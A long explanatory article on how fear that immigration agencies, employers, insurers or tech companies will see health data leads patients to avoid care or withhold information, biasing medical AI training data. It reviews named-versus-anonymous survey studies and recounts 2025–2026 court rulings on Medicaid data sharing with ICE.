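# How surveillance fears distort the data that medical AI learns from

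## How can fear of being watched change what a medical AI learns?

Medical AI is software that uses patterns in earlier patients' data to estimate something about a patient's health, such as whether she has depression or will need a hospital bed next year. The model finds these patterns itself in its training data, the examples it learns from. In health care, most of those examples are records that clinics, hospitals and insurers kept for other purposes. Conversations with chatbots are a newer source. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), which announced a feature that connects medical records to ChatGPT, reports that more than 300 million people ask the chatbot health questions each week.

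Both sources depend on people turning up and telling the truth, and some people have a reason not to. Surveillance fear is the expectation that a person's health information will reach a third party, meaning someone outside their care, who could use it against them. The third party might be an immigration agency, an employer, an insurer or a technology company. The fear can change behaviour even if it is mistaken. A woman who believes that her clinic reports to the police will keep equally quiet whether or not it does.

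Patients who haven't heard that immigration authorities may see their data have no reason to withhold information, so their records stay complete. For KFF Health News' *With ICE Using Medicaid Data, Hospitals and States Are in a Bind*, reporters asked hospitals whether they warn patients that applying for Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes, may expose their details to Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). None of the hospitals that answered said they do so directly.

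### From a conversation to a label

Suppose a patient tells a doctor that she has slept badly for two months. The doctor types a note, picks a diagnosis code from a standard list and perhaps orders a blood test. The clinic sends the insurer a bill with that code. All of this makes up the record, and every piece of it depends on people's choices, such as what the patient mentioned and what the doctor thought to ask. The review *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (2020) treats electronic records as reflecting a mix of the patient, the provider and the health system, with important gaps.

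Training an AI on that record is a secondary use, meaning any use other than the patient's own care. Institutions often pseudonymise the data first by replacing names with codes. They keep a code for each person so that a model predicting next year's hospital stays can connect a visit this year with an admission the next. Anyone who holds the key to the codes, or knows enough dates and places, can use these linked records to identify the patient. The FTC's *Mobile Health Apps Interactive Tool*, a guide for app developers from the US consumer-protection agency, warns that information may still identify someone after the name and address are removed.

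The developer also needs a label, the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict. For depression, this might be just the presence or absence of a depression code. Labels can be wrong for ordinary reasons. In *A Review of Challenges and Opportunities in Machine Learning for Health*, Ghassemi, Naumann and colleagues (2018) list poor disease labelling as a basic difficulty of electronic records. *Fair Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2022) mentions models that use certain phrases in clinical notes as a proxy for cardiovascular disease.

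Missing data causes the most trouble here, because developers often give patients without a test result a negative label, even though untested patients can be ill. When clinicians test some groups less than others at the same level of risk, the labels for the undertested group become less accurate (Chang, Sjoding and Wiens, 2022, *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*). That paper studied clinicians' habits rather than patients' fear, but a patient who withholds information out of fear can also end up with no diagnosis code and therefore a negative label.

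### One patient, four responses

Ana, an invented patient, is 34, cleans offices at night and has been depressed since the spring, with occasional thoughts of suicide. If she isn't afraid of being watched, she tells her doctor all this, and the doctor enters a depression code and starts treatment. A developer who later builds a depression model then gets one correct example, with her age, symptoms, prescription and the label "depressed".

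Now suppose that she has read about immigration officers and medical data, and cancels the appointment. This is **care avoidance**, which means delaying or forgoing care or health coverage, so that no record is created. If she has never used the clinic, she is absent from the dataset. If she came in two years ago with a sprained wrist, she has a row with no depression code, and under the usual rule for blanks she counts as a patient without depression. She may also go to an emergency department months later, when she is much sicker. The dataset then includes her crisis but not the milder depression that came before it. With enough patients like that, depression in her group will look more severe than it usually is.

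Ana might instead keep the appointment but say only that she is tired. **Withholding** means seeking care or advice but leaving out, softening or falsifying information. The doctor codes insomnia and orders a thyroid test, which comes back normal. This is arguably worse for the model than her absence, because it adds a false example to the dataset, in which bad sleep, fatigue and a normal thyroid are labeled "not depressed". A model that learns from many records like hers will treat exhaustion in such women as a sign of nothing serious. She could also withhold from a chatbot by asking for sleep tips without mentioning suicide, and no doctor would be there to see her face.

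An **opt-out** doesn't affect Ana's own treatment. She tells the doctor everything, gets her prescription, and then tells the health service not to use her existing record for purposes such as research. Her doctor still sees the full chart, but the developer's dataset contains nothing about her, so it has one fewer true case of depression and one fewer night-shift cleaner.

Clinicians and institutions can also act on Ana's behalf, through **altered recording or sharing**. Her doctor, worried about who might read the chart, writes "stress at work" and leaves out the depression code, but still prescribes an antidepressant. The dataset then contains a treatment but no matching diagnosis, so her label is wrong again. Or the doctor records everything but the hospital declines to share its records with researchers, so the dataset loses Ana and every other patient there, including those who weren't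 afraid.

A developer looking at the finished dataset cannot tell these stories apart, or tell most of them from good health. The effect on the model depends on the disclosure rate, which is the share of true cases of a condition that are recorded as cases. If only half of the depressed people in Ana's group get the code, a model that fits the records perfectly will put that group's risk at about half its true level, and testing it against the same records will not reveal the error.

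### What confidentiality and HIPAA cover

Doctors have a duty to keep what they learn in treatment confidential, but that duty has always had exceptions. In the United States, the main federal law on medical confidentiality is HIPAA, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act, and its protection depends on who holds the data. According to HHS, the federal health department, those who must comply are health plans (including Medicaid), most providers, the clearinghouses that convert billing data between formats, and the contractors that handle records for any of these. Life insurers, employers and most police forces do not have to comply.

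Under HIPAA, a clinic may share records for treatment, payment and public-health reporting. It generally needs the patient's written permission to give them to her employer or sell them. Police can get records in more ways than many patients would guess. Under HHS guidance, a provider may release records in response to a court order or a warrant. It may also answer an administrative request if the information is relevant to a legitimate inquiry and the request is specific and limited. To help officers locate a suspect, a provider may disclose a few facts, including the person's name, address, social security number, and date and time of treatment. HIPAA does not apply to information that no longer identifies anyone, so it does not restrict secondary use of that information.

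HIPAA does not cover most consumer apps, wherever their data comes from, because no clinic or insurer offers them. According to HHS, once a patient has her records sent to an outside app of her choosing, HIPAA stops protecting that copy, and the clinic cannot refuse to send it on the ground that the app will share it for research. HIPAA usually doesn't cover general-purpose chatbots either. Other federal rules mostly hold a company to its own promises. The FTC can act against a company that promises privacy and then shares the data, and most health apps must notify users when identifying information gets out without their authorisation.

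Users may not know any of this. Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns*, interviewed 21 Americans who used general chatbots for mental-health support and found that some mistakenly believed HIPAA protected those conversations as it would a talk with a licensed therapist. The lack of legal protection does not lead such users to withhold information, at least until they learn of it.

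### Whom people fear, and what each could do

An immigration agency could use health data to find someone, and a diagnosis hardly matters for this because an address is enough. KFF's *CMS Plans to Share Data with ICE Could Exacerbate Immigrant Families' Fears* (2025), from a health-policy research organisation, describes a notice by the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicaid. Under the notice, ICE would receive data including citizenship and immigration status, location and phone numbers. NPR's *Medicaid can share data with ICE* adds that ICE rescinded a 2013 policy against using such data for enforcement, so that assurance no longer held for people who had enrolled under it.

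The first recipient of data can also pass it on to others. *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir* (Joffe-Block, 2026) describes court filings showing that Medicaid officials improperly gave ICE data about millions of people, and that ICE then shared the data with Palantir, a data-analytics company.

Police could use a record as evidence, or to learn where a person was on a given evening. An employer who learned of Ana's depression could pass her over for promotion or find a reason to fire her. A life insurer could charge her more or turn her down. Her health insurer already has her diagnosis from the bills, so the worry is how it will use information it legitimately holds.

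Technology companies could use what people tell them to train models or target advertising, or sell the data along with the business. In The Record's *ChatGPT Health feature draws concern from privacy critics over sensitive medical data*, the privacy lawyer Sara Geoghegan objected that OpenAI is bound only by its own promises and can change its terms at any time. OpenAI has since changed them. At the July 2026 launch, it promised not to train its foundation models on conversations that drew on connected medical records, whatever the user's settings. The November 2026 version of its *Health Privacy Notice* still excludes the synced records themselves, but lets the company use conversations that refer to them to improve its models, depending on the user's settings.

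### Shame, cost and distance leave similar gaps

Many people withhold information from their doctors for reasons unrelated to third parties. In *Prevalence of and Factors Associated With Patient Nondisclosure of Medically Relevant Information*, Levy, Scherer and colleagues (2018) surveyed American adults about what they had kept from clinicians and why. The most common reason was not wanting to be lectured, and embarrassment also ranked high. Not wanting the information in the medical record was much less common, but not rare. That reason is ambiguous, because a patient may worry more about what her next doctor will think of her than about what an agency will.

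Poor access to care leaves gaps in medical data even when nobody decides to hide anything. A person who skips a visit because she cannot afford it, or because she lives hours from a clinic, generates no record. A patient who shares no language with her doctor may describe only half her symptoms. *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* notes that uninsured Black and Hispanic patients in the United States are less likely than privately insured white patients to have a primary care provider with electronic records. Blumenthal (2017), a health-policy scholar writing in *The Milbank Quarterly*, worried that digital exchange would make patients more reluctant to share information, but pointed out that they had long withheld it when records were on paper.

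The reasons patients withhold information can also overlap. In *Discrimination, trust, and withholding information from providers*, Nong, Williamson and colleagues (2022) asked a national sample whether they had ever kept information from a provider because of concerns about privacy or security, which is close to asking about fear of surveillance. Of the factors they tested, past discrimination in health care had the strongest association with answering "yes", ahead of distrust of how providers use health information. Some reported privacy concerns may therefore reflect past bad treatment.

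The distinction matters because an interpreter will not relieve a patient's fear of deportation, and a confidentiality law will not help someone who cannot afford a visit. Researchers cannot identify the cause from a single snapshot of incomplete records. They get better evidence when access to the data, or what people believe about that access, changes while prices, clinics and languages stay the same.

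### The suspected loop

Together, these effects suggest a feedback loop. When an agency or company gains access to health data, some patients who hear of it avoid care, withhold information or opt out of data sharing, and some clinicians write less down. Data about frightened groups become sparser and less accurate, so a model trained on them misses more illness in those groups. Their care gets worse, which gives them another reason to stay away, and the data become sparser still. Whether the loop would intensify or level off depends on how strongly each step affects the next.

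The evidence is much stronger for the early steps in this chain than for the later ones. Court filings and official notices document the access. Researchers have measured the behaviour directly in some settings, but much of the commentary on new policies consists of forecasts. KFF's *Potential Implications of the New Medicaid Data Sharing Agreement*, for example, plausibly predicts that immigrant families, including their citizen children, will become more reluctant to use coverage and care. Some changes in behaviour are easier to detect in medical records than others. Missed visits show up as a drop in attendance, but withheld symptoms leave no trace, so measuring them requires a second source, such as an anonymous survey.

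The argument that distorted patient records lead to distorted models is mostly inference. It is well established that missing or wrong labels can bias models, as in the work of Chang and colleagues on undertesting, but this does not show that fear of surveillance has damaged a particular medical AI. Nong and colleagues call the implications of withholding for data-driven care "under-explored". A direct test would need to compare a model's predictions for people who had withheld information with their true diagnoses. The idea that a worse model in turn increases fear is weaker still, because patients seldom know that a model has assessed them. Developers might be a more likely source of increased fear, since they could respond to sparse data by seeking access to more of it, but that is also conjecture.

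## How much do people leave out when their answers can be traced to them?

Researchers have measured withholding mainly in two ways. Some have asked people whether they ever held something back from a clinician. These surveys cover whole populations but measure withholding crudely. Others have asked the same health questions on named and anonymous forms, and treated the difference in the answers as a measure of what people hide. This method measures withholding better, but it has been used mostly with soldiers and police officers.

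### What national surveys find

The main American figures come from the Health Information National Trends Survey (HINTS), which the National Cancer Institute, a federal agency, mails to randomly chosen home addresses. Several waves have included a yes-or-no question about whether people had ever kept something from a provider because they were concerned about the privacy or security of their medical record. In the 2011–12 wave, 12.3% of adults said yes (Patel, Beckjord and colleagues, 2015, *The Role of Health Care Experience and Consumer Information Efficacy*). In pooled data from five waves between 2011 and 2018, 10.8% of women said yes (Ajayi, Olowolaju and colleagues, 2023, *Association between patient-provider communication and withholding information due to privacy concerns*).

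Patel and colleagues estimated that, with other characteristics held equal, 24% of people who rated their care fair or poor had withheld information, against 8% of those who rated it excellent. Withholding could be a cause of poor care as well as a result of it, since a doctor with incomplete information may well give worse care. Asian Americans were about twice as likely as white Americans to have withheld information.

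Among the women Ajayi and colleagues studied, Black, Hispanic and Asian respondents all had higher odds of withholding information than white respondents, and current and former smokers had higher odds than women who had never smoked. The study's figures also imply that roughly 17% of women in severe psychological distress withheld information, compared with 9% of those with little or no distress. HINTS does not record what people withheld, so it is unknown whether these women were withholding information about their distress.

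Patel and colleagues found no association between how much patients withhold and whether their doctor keeps electronic records, which other institutions can access. *Trust Me, I'm a Doctor* (Walker, Johnson and colleagues, 2017), which compared the 2011 and 2014 waves, found none either. An earlier analysis that Walker and colleagues describe had suggested that good care was masking a link. If patients whose doctors use electronic records also rate their care more highly, and people who rate their care highly withhold less, that could hide any extra withholding linked to the records. Walker and colleagues adjusted for quality of care and still found no association. But by 2014 about 95% of their respondents thought their doctor had electronic records, which left few people to compare them with.

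By contrast, a different federal survey found that one in ten patients withheld information from providers with electronic records, compared with 6% for providers with paper records, according to *ONC*, a trade-press item in Becker's Hospital Review. A gap that small could easily come from differences between the patients who go to each kind of practice.

Walker and colleagues found that people who worried about strangers seeing their faxed records were several times more likely to have withheld something, while worry about electronic transfer had no clear effect of its own. But in Patel and colleagues' data, 59% of adults worried about both methods and very few about only one, so the analysis can barely separate the two worries. A general worry about who ends up with the record seems a more likely explanation than worry about a particular technology.

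### Is it the record, or the doctor's opinion?

The HINTS question asks only about withholding because of privacy concerns, so it cannot show how privacy compares with other reasons. In 2015, Levy and colleagues surveyed 2,011 adults on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks, and 2,499 people aged 50 or over from a web panel. They asked, without specifying a reason, whether people had ever avoided telling a clinician any of seven fairly ordinary things, such as eating badly, skipping prescribed medicine or disagreeing with the doctor's advice. In the Mechanical Turk group, 81% said they had avoided telling a clinician at least one of them, as did 61% of the older group.

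The same respondents also answered questions about depression, suicidal thoughts, abuse and sexual assault (Levy, Scherer and colleagues, 2019, *Assessment of Patient Nondisclosures to Clinicians of Experiencing Imminent Threats*). Among people who had experienced at least one of these, 48% of the Mechanical Turk group and 40% of the older group had kept at least one from a clinician. For suicidal thoughts alone, the figures were 38% and 37%.

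Respondents could tick as many reasons as they liked. The table gives the percentage of times they chose each of three reasons when they had withheld something.

| Reason for withholding | Ordinary matters, Mechanical Turk | Ordinary matters, aged 50+ | Serious threats, Mechanical Turk | Serious threats, aged 50+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not wanting to be judged or lectured | 81.8% | 64.1% | 66.4% | 53.4% |
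| Embarrassment | 60.9% | 49.9% | 72.7% | 70.9% |
| Not wanting it in the medical record | 34.5% | 30.6% | 57.1% | 52.7% |

When people hold back information about diet and exercise, they cite concern about their medical record much less often than not wanting to be lectured. For depression, suicidal thoughts and violence, the share citing the record is more than 20 percentage points higher in both groups, and among the over-50s it matches the share citing fear of judgement. Embarrassment is still a more common reason than the record for every topic in both groups. Concern about the record therefore matters most for the kind of information that a mental-health model would need, but it rarely seems to be people's only reason for holding back.

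These answers do not show who respondents thought would read their records. In the list for ordinary matters, the only option that involved a clinician passing on information was telling the patient's family, and people chose it about 13% of the time. There was no option for an employer, an insurer or the police. Respondents may also have come up with their reasons afterwards, as Levy and colleagues acknowledge.

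### The trouble with "have you ever"

All of these questions cover a lifetime, so a man who hid a smoking habit once in 1995 and a woman who hides suicidal thoughts at every appointment each count as one "yes". Such answers can't show how many cases of an illness went unrecorded, and the HINTS figure of 12% therefore can't be converted into a disclosure rate of 88%. The questions about serious threats come closer to measuring this because they start from people who had the problem. But someone who hid her depression from one doctor may have told the next, and the record would then be correct.

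Questions that ask whether someone has ever withheld information are particularly bad at measuring change. *Individuals’ Perceptions of the Privacy and Security of Medical Records* (2021), a short bulletin from the federal health-IT office, reports that under 10% of people had done so, down from 15% in 2014. Ajayi and colleagues report a similar fall among women, from 13.4% in 2011 to 8.3% in 2018. Most of the fall must have come from people forgetting, people reading the question differently, or a change in who returned the form. A person who has ever withheld information cannot truthfully answer "no" later, however candid she has become, and the adult population does not turn over fast enough to remove a third of the yeses in seven years.

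The choice of respondents alone can shift the figure by a couple of percentage points. Patel and colleagues got 12.3% from the 2011 wave. Walker and colleagues got 14.8% from the same wave because they kept only people who had answered every question used in their analysis, which excluded anyone without a recent medical visit.

Only about a third of the people sampled for HINTS reply. People who fear what the government might do with their medical details are unlikely to mail some of them to a federal agency that has their address, so the surveys probably miss the most frightened people. All of the figures above also predate the 2025 plan to share Medicaid data with immigration officers. The figures are good evidence that withholding information over privacy concerns is neither rare nor typical, but they are of little use for more precise estimates.

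### The same questions, with and without a name

A better approach is to ask people the same questions twice, once with their answers traceable and once anonymously. In 2008 the US Army gave 3,502 soldiers from one infantry brigade its routine health check for troops returning from deployment. Researchers invited 2,500 of them to fill in an anonymous questionnaire with much the same questions at the same time, and 1,712 did so. Soldiers reported depression, post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), suicidal thoughts and interest in getting care two to four times as often on the anonymous form as in the health check.

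The soldiers completed both forms at about the same time, so their health had no time to change in between. Self-selection is a more serious concern, because soldiers with symptoms might have been more willing to take part. But a rough calculation shows that it cannot explain the whole difference. If none of the 788 soldiers who declined had symptoms, the anonymous rates for all 2,500 invited soldiers would be 68.5% of those reported. That is still about 1.4 to 2.7 times the rates on the routine form, assuming the invited soldiers were typical of the brigade.

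Fear may not explain the whole gap. Of the soldiers who screened positive for depression or PTSD, 20.3% said they had been uncomfortable answering the routine check honestly. But if anonymous rates were at least double those on the routine form, that form would have missed at least half of the affected soldiers, far more than a fifth. Some may have rushed through a compulsory questionnaire, and others may have been unwilling to admit their discomfort even anonymously.

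Fear, Seddon and colleagues (2012), in *Does anonymity increase the reporting of mental health symptoms?*, handled self-selection better. They visited British bases in Iraq in early 2009 and handed out two versions of a questionnaire alternately, only one of which had spaces for name, date of birth, service number and addresses. Of the 612 people approached, 611 completed it. The researchers promised everyone that commanders would not see individual answers.

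Of the soldiers who completed the anonymous version, 4.8% had probable PTSD, compared with 1.7% of those who completed the named one. The gap was similar for symptoms just below that threshold. For common mental disorders, mostly anxiety and depression, the figures were 22.9% and 18.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. Fear and colleagues call the contrast between PTSD and common mental disorders puzzling and suggest that soldiers may see PTSD as a greater sign of weakness.

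There may be less of a puzzle than the researchers think. The PTSD result rests on 20 people, 15 on one version and five on the other, and a few different answers would have erased it. The result for common mental disorders went in the same direction, and a sample of this size could not rule out a moderate effect. The study therefore doesn't prove that soldiers are frank about anxiety and depression when they give their names. The survey team also handed out the forms in turn, which is not quite random allocation, though they saw nobody swapping forms and the two groups were similar in most respects.

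Fear and colleagues also asked soldiers about their attitudes to getting help. Those who answered anonymously were more likely than those who gave their names to agree that they would be seen as weak (47% against 34%) or that seeking help would be too embarrassing. But almost the same share in each group, 42% and 41%, said that seeking help would affect their career. This suggests that part of what soldiers held back when they gave their names was probably due to embarrassment rather than fear of consequences.

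*Mental health screening amongst police officers* (Marshall, Milligan-Saville and colleagues, 2021) compared the symptoms officers reported to their employer with those they reported to university researchers. An Australian police force ran an online mental-health check in which officers gave their names and knew that a police psychologist might follow up. Within six weeks, the researchers sent the same officers the same questions and promised that the force would not see anyone's answers in identifiable form. The 90 officers who completed both reported to the force 76.3% of the symptoms they reported to the researchers.

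The shortfall was clear for anxiety and PTSD. There was also a shortfall for depression and stress, but it was too small to distinguish from chance. Men and women under-reported about equally. Constables and senior constables declared 65% of their symptoms, while inspectors and superintendents declared 82%. Marshall and colleagues connect the difference to job security. Of the study's findings, this gap looks the most like surveillance fear, since a junior officer has more to lose if the force decides he is unfit. However, it is only borderline significant, and 18 of the 90 officers would not give their rank.

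Using the same people twice removes differences between groups but creates other problems. The employer's check always came first, so it may have prompted officers to think about their mental health and report more the second time. Marshall and colleagues admit this and recommend that future studies vary the order. The second survey was also not really anonymous, because the researchers used staff numbers to match the two sets of answers. The study therefore compares an employer reading the answers with a university reading them. That is arguably the better comparison for studying surveillance fear, though an officer who distrusted the promise would have held back both times.

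Only a small minority of the 694 officers the force invited completed both forms. Marshall and colleagues argue that these volunteers were probably more at ease with the subject than other officers, and that the true shortfall is therefore larger. It could also be smaller, if officers who had just hidden something from the force were especially glad to tell someone else.

### Do the sickest people hide the most?

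Marshall and colleagues found that officers with more symptoms declared a smaller share of them to their employer. The third with the fewest symptoms declared 84.1% of them, the middle third 73.8% and the most ill third 70.3%. If people hide a larger share as they get sicker, records built on their answers would understate severe illness the most. An employer also could not correct for this simply by lowering the score at which it offers help, as it could if everyone hid a quarter of their symptoms.

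Regression to the mean could produce part of this pattern without anyone hiding anything. Marshall and colleagues sorted officers into thirds by their total symptoms. Suppose that total came from the confidential survey, and an officer scores about 20 points in a normal week and 25 in a bad one. If he fills in the confidential survey in a bad week and reports to the force in a normal one, he lands in the most ill group and seems to have hidden a fifth of his symptoms from the force. Another officer who fills in the confidential survey in a good week lands in a lower group and seems unusually frank. The more scores vary from week to week, the steeper this false gradient becomes.

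Marshall and colleagues do not list regression to the mean among their limitations. They do consider fluctuating symptoms, and argue that symptoms rise as well as fall over six weeks. That is a reasonable defence of the overall 76.3%, but not of the comparison between the thirds. Sorting the officers by a separate measure, such as a clinical interview, would have avoided the problem.

Other studies also suggest that under-reporting grows with severity. Distressed women in HINTS withheld more. In both of Levy and colleagues' samples, people in worse health were slightly more likely to have kept one of the ordinary matters from a clinician. But sicker people see more doctors and have more to tell them, so they have had more chances to withhold something at least once. Several kinds of evidence make the pattern plausible, but no single study here establishes it.

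### Checking the answers against a diagnosis

Comparisons with an anonymous form all assume that the anonymous answers are closer to the truth. Fear et al. and Marshall et al. both justify this by arguing that nobody gains anything by exaggerating on a form without consequences. That is sensible, but people can also be careless when nobody will hold them to their answers. A medical diagnosis provides an independent check.

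US service members must fill in a health form before they deploy, which includes a question on whether they have sought counselling or care for their mental health in the past year. For *Low validity of self-report in identifying recent mental health diagnosis*, Nevin (2009) searched the military's own database for the diagnoses of 15,195 people who had deployed to Afghanistan. Of the 465 who had a recent mental-health diagnosis and a form on file, only 224 (48.2%) had answered yes.

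Here the military already had in its database the diagnoses that people left off the form. Answering no only made whoever reviewed the form less likely to notice the diagnosis, which may have been enough for someone who wanted to deploy.

Not all of the other 241 people were hiding something. About a sixth of the diagnoses in the wider group were for attention-deficit disorders, which many people would not consider a mental-health matter. A doctor may also have entered a code for low mood during a visit about something else, in which case the patient had not "sought" mental-health care. Nevin's sample also included only people who deployed. It leaves out anyone who answered yes and had to stay home because of it, which makes the sample look less honest than service members in general.

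Nevin's sample also included seven people with a form on file who had been hospitalized mainly for psychiatric reasons, and six of them answered yes. Seven people are too few to prove much, but the result does not fit the idea that the most ill always hide the most. Perhaps they saw no point in hiding their illness, since a hospital stay is hard to conceal from one's unit.

### Experiments in which anonymity changed little

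Randomly assigning privacy can rule out most of these alternative explanations, and two studies that did this found no simple effect. In *Effects of Anonymity versus Examinee Name on a Measure of Depressive Symptoms*, Merino-Soto, Copez-Lonzoy and colleagues (2022) gave a ten-question depression scale to 189 pupils at a state school in Lima, and randomly chose which classrooms would write their names on it. The anonymous pupils scored 2.98 on average, and those who gave their names scored 2.90.

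So putting a name on a form does not always change the answers. These pupils had little to fear from giving their names, since it was a research exercise and no employer or official was waiting for the results. But the British soldiers were also promised confidentiality, and they still reported less PTSD when they gave their names. They may not have believed the promise, or the difference may have arisen by chance because the numbers were small. Most of the Lima pupils also had few symptoms, so we can't learn much from their answers about what severely depressed people would do.

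In *Impact of different privacy conditions and incentives on survey response rate*, Murdoch, Simon and colleagues (2014) mailed questionnaires about trauma and mental health to 324 male veterans of the 1990–91 Gulf War era, all of whom had applied for PTSD disability benefits. They divided the veterans into groups at random. Some got a questionnaire with an identifying number on the front page. Others had the number only on the return envelope, which staff separated from the questionnaire on arrival. The rest returned an unmarked questionnaire in an unmarked envelope and sent a separate postcard saying they had replied.

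Fifteen percent of respondents reported sexual abuse when the number was on the questionnaire, compared with 33% when it was on the envelope and 14% when they were fully anonymous. If privacy simply made people more honest, disclosure should have risen at each step. Positive screens for PTSD and depression, if anything, fell as privacy increased, though those differences could be due to chance.

Murdoch and colleagues suspect that different kinds of people replied at each level of privacy. They could check this because they had disguised a code in each questionnaire's return address that gave broad facts about the man, such as whether he was 50 or over and whether he had recently used veterans' mental-health services. Only a third of the fully anonymous respondents had used those services, compared with 54% and 65% in the less private groups. The men assigned to full anonymity happened to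 use less health care to begin with, but this did not explain the whole difference in mental-health visits. A higher rate on an anonymous survey may therefore mean that more affected people replied, rather than that people replied more truthfully.

This is a real objection to the American soldier comparison, where almost a third of those invited declined. It is a weak objection to the British one, where practically everyone took part, and it doesn't apply to the claim that the 90 police officers gave different answers on two occasions. Murdoch and colleagues' own trial was also small, with 60 to 70 replies at each level of privacy, and they designed it mainly to test whether paying people more would bring in more replies.

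Its participants were also unusual because they had applied to the Department of Veterans Affairs for PTSD compensation, and the questionnaire came on the letterhead of one of the department's hospitals. They had no reason to hide PTSD from the sender and might even have wanted it on file, whereas a police constable has an incentive to hide it. Being identifiable should push answers toward whatever the likely reader rewards, so a single number is unlikely to describe its effect in every setting.

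Anonymous answers can also be incomplete. Murdoch and colleagues cite their earlier work, in which veterans under-reported sexual assault in the military by a factor of three, even when staff separated the questionnaires from the numbered envelopes. When anonymous answers are incomplete, the gap between named and anonymous answers understates how much people hide.

### What promises of confidentiality do

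If people hold back because they expect someone else to find out, a credible promise of confidentiality should make them more open. *Influence of physician confidentiality assurances on adolescents' willingness to disclose information* (1997) describes a randomised trial with 562 pupils at three California high schools. Each pupil listened to a recording of a visit to a doctor who promised complete confidentiality, promised it with conditions, or did not mention it. The pupils then reported anonymously how they would behave with that doctor.

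Of the pupils who heard either promise, 46.5% were willing to discuss sex, drugs and mental health, compared with 39% of those who heard none. The promise seems to have had a larger effect on willingness to come back for another visit, which rose from 53% to 67%. Even after hearing a promise, more than half of the pupils were unwilling to discuss the sensitive subjects.

The trial measured what teenagers said they would tell a doctor on a tape. A teenager who says she would tell him about her drinking may not do so in a real appointment, so the trial shows that assurances change attitudes, but it doesn't show that they make records more complete. Teenagers also usually worry about their parents finding out. *A Matter of Trust*, a review of confidentiality in the treatment of young people with mental disorders, describes minors' fear that the doctor will tell their parents about contraception,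 sex or drugs. An adult who fears an immigration agency may not be reassured by a doctor who can't control what the agency can obtain.

The California trial also found that pupils were less willing to return when doctors were honest about the limits of confidentiality. Of the pupils who heard the unconditional promise, 72% would have returned, against 62% of those who heard the conditional one. Doctors usually cannot keep an unconditional promise, since the law requires them to report some things. But 62% is still above the 53% among pupils whose doctor never raised the subject, so even a promise with exceptions may be better than saying nothing. Saying nothing appears to be common, since *A Matter of Trust* cites research in which most adolescents had never discussed confidentiality with their mental-health provider.

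## Do people stay away from care when outside agencies may see their data?

In 2025 the US government broke a promise to Medicaid patients that immigration officers would not use the information on their application forms. It also stepped up immigration arrests at about the same time, so in most of the evidence it is hard to separate the broken promise's effect on whether people sought care from the effect of the arrests.

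### How immigration officers got Medicaid data

CMS also told applicants on its website that it used their details only to run its health programmes. Neither this promise nor ICE's 2013 policy was law, as Judge Vince Chhabria, who is hearing a challenge by several states, pointed out in August 2025 in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025). He noted that several federal statutes seem to permit, and sometimes require, agencies to give such data to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which includes ICE. He also doubted that CMS could have kept to its policy if DHS had objected.

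The transfers began in June 2025. According to the Economic Policy Institute's timeline, *HHS shares personal information on Medicaid recipients with immigration enforcement agency*, HHS officials told CMS on 10 June to send DHS data on people in California, Illinois, Washington state and the District of Columbia. The data included names, addresses and immigration status. All four places use their own money to cover immigrants without legal status. Federal Medicaid excludes these immigrants, although it may pay hospitals for treating them in an emergency.

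On 9 July CMS and ICE signed an agreement that gave selected ICE staff direct access to the national Medicaid database. The database holds records on more than 78 million people, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case history, *State of California v. U.S. Department of Health and Human Services*. The agreement listed social security numbers, race and ethnicity among the data to be shared, and also mentioned bank details and internet addresses. KFF notes that the agreement did not limit ICE to noncitizens' records.

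Twenty states had sued by then, and on 12 August Chhabria blocked the use of their data for immigration enforcement. He objected that the agencies had reversed a long-standing policy without considering how this would affect Medicaid or the people who had relied on it. US administrative law requires agencies to give reasons for such changes. He did not find that the sharing itself was illegal. The order protected only the states that had sued. Chhabria remarked that they had asked only about their own data, though they could presumably have asked him to suspend the policy nationwide.

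The agencies then gave their reasons. ICE withdrew its 2013 policy and argued that the interests of people in the country unlawfully who had relied on it deserved "little to no weight". On 29 December, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let part of the sharing go ahead in its second *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025). Judge Chhabria called the agencies' documents "hardly masterpieces" but accepted their reasoning on sharing basic details.

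For the 22 states now suing, he allowed CMS to share only the citizenship and immigration status, address, phone number, date of birth and Medicaid ID of people living in the country unlawfully. CMS could not share medical records or any data about citizens and permanent residents. If it could not separate the permitted data from the rest, it could not share the permitted data either.

That last condition is hard to meet because, as KFF notes, the version of the database available to researchers has no marker for undocumented people. The closest category, people who qualify only for emergency care, also includes lawful immigrants, such as green-card holders still in the five-year wait for full coverage.

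CMS broke the order within weeks. In January 2026 it sent ICE two files. One covered millions of people, including lawful residents, and ICE passed it to Palantir. The other covered refugees in Minnesota and included US citizens. At a hearing on 30 April, the government agreed to stop using the 22 states' data until the judge clarified the limits, as Adlin reported in *Gov't Pauses Medicaid Data Use For ICE Amid Injunction Fight* (2026). Judge Chhabria paused the sharing in late May. According to Joffe-Block, CMS then accidentally sent ICE the large file again while trying to share data from states that had not sued. ICE deleted that copy, but a search the next day found that half a dozen users still had the January version.

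On 3 September 2026 Chhabria ruled that ICE may not have the data of people with valid visas, according to Becker's *California judge limits ICE access to Medicaid data*. He told the two sides to agree on terms for others who are in the country lawfully but temporarily. Law360's *Calif. Judge Seeks Clearer Limits On ICE Use Of Medicaid Data* adds that he was unsure how his order should apply to people who came to the US as children and have temporary protection from deportation. All of his rulings up to that point were preliminary, so they control access to the data while the case continues but don't decide whether the policy is lawful.

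None of these limits apply in the other 28 states or the District of Columbia. CHLPI's *Medicaid Data Sharing with ICE* (2026), an overview from a health-law centre at Harvard, reported in April that ICE was still obtaining and using data from the states that had not sued. Some of those states have gone further than the federal government, such as Louisiana, which requires its agencies to report noncitizens who apply for public benefits. In a separate case, a federal judge in New York declined to block a wider HHS plan to share aid recipients' information with DHS and other agencies because the nonprofits challenging it had not shown irreparable harm (Law360's *NY Judge Won't Block HHS Sharing Of Aid Recipients' Info*).

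Whether ICE could lawfully get an undocumented Californian's address from Medicaid changed four times between May 2025 and June 2026. Few patients can have followed these changes, so their behaviour probably depends more on what they hear from relatives and the news than on the order in force at the time.

### Emergency visits in Los Angeles

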